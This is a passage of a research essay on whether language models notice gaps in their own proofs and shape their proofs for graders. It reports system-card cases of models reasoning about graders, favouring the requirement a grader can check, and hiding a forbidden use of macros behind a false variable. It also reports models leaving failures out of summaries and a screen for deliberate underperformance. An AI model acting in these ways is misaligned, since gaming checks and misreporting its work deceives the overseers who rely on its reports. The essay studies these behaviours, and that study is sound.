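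Some of the apparent false alarms may also be real faults. When a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, replaced the earlier model as judge, it flagged 35% of the ordinary Claude 3.7's solutions, apparently before anyone checked by hand.

The larger difficulty is that recognising a fault later doesn't show that the model noticed it while writing. Each question was about whether a single step was obviously invalid, and a model trying to finish a proof may never consider that. Arkoudas and Batzoglou's models likewise wrote inferences that they rejected when judging them in isolation. Shortcuts are also defined to include only obvious faults, which are easier to recognise. A model might miss a subtler fault, such as applying a theorem without checking its conditions, both while writing and when questioned later.

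The shortcuts also tended to recur on the same problems. The ordinary version of Claude 3.7 made two new attempts at each problem where it had taken a confirmed shortcut, and 17 of these 26 attempts contained one. Only five of the 17 reached the right answer. The model seems to keep getting stuck in the same place, whether or not it could recognise the result as a gap.

### Blindness to their own errors

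If models usually knew where their gaps were, they should be good at grading their own proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues had four models judge proofs by all four, and three were less accurate on their own proofs than on the others'. OpenAI's o3 did worst, judging 76.9% of its own proofs correctly but about 85% of the other models' proofs. The other models also judged roughly 85% of o3's proofs correctly, so those proofs weren't simply harder to judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 79.4% of its own proofs correctly and o4-mini 81.3%, while Qwen3, the exception, judged 84.4% correctly.

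These differences suggest that a model can repeat its mistake when it reads the proof again. The evidence is limited because the test set had 292 proofs in total and overall accuracy doesn't distinguish wrongly accepted proofs from wrongly rejected ones. But conscious bluffing can't easily explain why a model misjudges its own work in a separate grading task, where it gains nothing by defending the proof.

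In another experiment, however, o4-mini could often tell that one of its proofs was worse than another, even though it was an unreliable judge of a single proof. It wrote eight proofs for each hard problem and then chose one. On average, 26% of its proofs were correct. The chosen proof was correct about 36% of the time when the model gave each proof a verdict or score, and 47% of the time when it compared the proofs in pairs. Seeing a second attempt may help the model notice an assumption that looked natural in the first.

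### What a claim of completeness tells the reader

Models present nearly all their proofs as complete, so doing so is only weak evidence that a proof is correct. Of every 100 proofs in the Open Proof Corpus, about 57 are flawed. The model admits failure in under 7% of the flawed proofs, or about four. If models never admit failure in correct proofs, they present the other 96 as complete, and 53 of those are flawed. Knowing that a model presented a proof as complete therefore lowers the chance that it is flawed from 57% to about 55%.

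An admission is much more informative, but it needn't reflect unusual self-knowledge. Almost all the admissions came from o3, the model that was worst at judging its own proofs. Its training may have made it more likely to admit failure without making it better at finding errors.

Work outside mathematics also suggests that noticing a problem and reporting it are separate abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 observes that early Claude models often failed to mention important information because they hadn't noticed it, while recent models increasingly notice it but still don't mention it. In one test, Anthropic asked models to summarise the record of an unsuccessful programming session, with failed tests or missing features. Claude Mythos Preview left out important failures in 27.6% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 3.7%. Failed tests are easier to notice than unproved steps,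 though, because an unproved step seldom produces an error message.

### Rewarding a model for finding its own faults

Before Shao and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath-V2 to assess its own proofs accurately, they asked the model to write a proof and grade it in the same response. It tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate grader easily found flaws. Yet it could improve the proof once the grader pointed those flaws out. Some gaps therefore remained because the model hadn't found them, although it was able to fix them.

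The training prompt then told the model to give itself full marks only if it could find no fault, and allowed it to report a fault it couldn't fix. The prompt described the worst response as a wrong solution that the model claims is correct.

The self-assessment counts for 24% of the reward. It is scored on how well it predicts the grader's score, multiplied by a mark for whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. Suppose the grader gives a proof 0.5 because of an omitted detail. The model's total reward is 0.62 if it also gives the proof 0.5 and describes the omission correctly, but at most 0.50 if it claims full marks.

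After training, Shao and colleagues tested the model on the 2024 IMO Shortlist. It made 32 separate attempts at each problem, revising each proof until it gave it full marks or had written eight versions. The proofs it rated highest scored significantly better than its average proof. It often recognised that a hard proof was invalid but reached its length limit before it could fix every fault. Shao and colleagues do not report how often the model made false claims before and after training, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

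A more basic problem is that the team's own grader marked these proofs, and the reward had taught the model to predict that grader. The model may have learned which steps the grader would reject, which is the same as knowing which steps are unproved only to the extent that the grader is right. The reward also discourages admitting gaps that the grader usually misses. These are the gaps that the approval view predicts, so a report of no gaps from such a model is weakest as evidence about them.

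*QED-Nano* used a simpler reward, based only on the marks for the proof, with no separate credit for an honest self-assessment. Since the training code is public, researchers could add that credit and have mathematicians, rather than the training grader, judge whether the model admitted more gaps. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee propose a stricter requirement that a system derive every claim the proof depends on, support it with a verified source, or mark it as unverified. Marking claims as unverified would help only with gaps the model can recognise.

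### Signs of thinking about graders

A model can know about a gap without thinking about a grader. Evidence that models do think about graders comes mainly from two Anthropic system cards and concerns office work and programming. While training Opus 4.8, Anthropic found that early versions sometimes reasoned about what "the grader" would check, even though the task had not mentioned one. One version, while adding a post to a social media scheduler, listed the features it thought the grader probably wanted. Anthropic saw no clear cases of this in the final model.

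One transcript comes closer to the behaviour the approval view describes. In an evaluation of biological risk, a version of Opus 4.8 without the usual safeguards faced two requirements that were hard to satisfy together. It favoured the one that was easier to check, reasoning that the grader probably couldn't verify the other. This was one of 780 transcripts Anthropic screened for deliberate underperformance, so it shows that a model can reason this way but not that it often does.

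Anthropic also looked for signs that the model was thinking about graders without writing about them. It recorded the network's activity at fifty random points in each of tens of thousands of training episodes, used a tool to translate each recording into a short description, and had a model classify the descriptions. In around 5% of episodes, the descriptions suggested awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's text had mentioned. In 0.5% of all episodes, including those where the prompt did mention grading, the model seemed to be thinking about the grader in order to exploit it. Anthropic doesn't treat these rates as precise, and the translation tool or the classifier could be wrong.

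The earlier card, for Claude Mythos Preview, describes individual cases. In one, the task prohibited macros, but the model used them anyway and defined an unused variable at the top of its script stating that it had not. The translated activity referred in part to a trick to mislead a checker, which the model's text didn't mention. Anthropic did not test whether this activity caused the behaviour. Neither card applies the method to flawed proofs, where researchers could use it to look for doubt at the sentence that contains the gap.

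### Knowing about a gap and choosing its place

Even if such a measurement showed that a model recognised a gap as it wrote, the gap's location might have nothing to do with a grader. A writer who can't prove the core step has to leave the gap there and can choose only how to word it.

Training can also favour hidden gaps in a model that doesn't know they are there. Rewards would have led Moya and colleagues' tiny model to copy flawed hints whether or not it could recognise the errors. When a grader picks the best of several finished proofs, the writer's knowledge can't affect the choice. If a model sincerely fails to recognise its gaps, that is therefore evidence against only the version of optimisation for approval in which the model writes for its grader.

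A better test would measure which gaps a model discloses among those it can recognise. Researchers could show the model its own proofs in a new conversation, with sound steps mixed in to measure false alarms, and then check whether the original proofs disclosed the gaps it identifies. Suppose the model recognises 50 gaps in steps that graders check well and 50 in steps they seldom check, but had disclosed 20 of the first group and only 5 of the second. Inability to see the gaps couldn't easily explain that difference.

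A trained habit could still explain why a model admits faults in its proofs, because a reward like DeepSeek's gives credit for admitting faults that the grader would have caught anyway. To test whether the model was writing for a particular reader, researchers would have to tell it that a different grader would mark the next proof, describe what that grader checks, and see whether its admissions changed.
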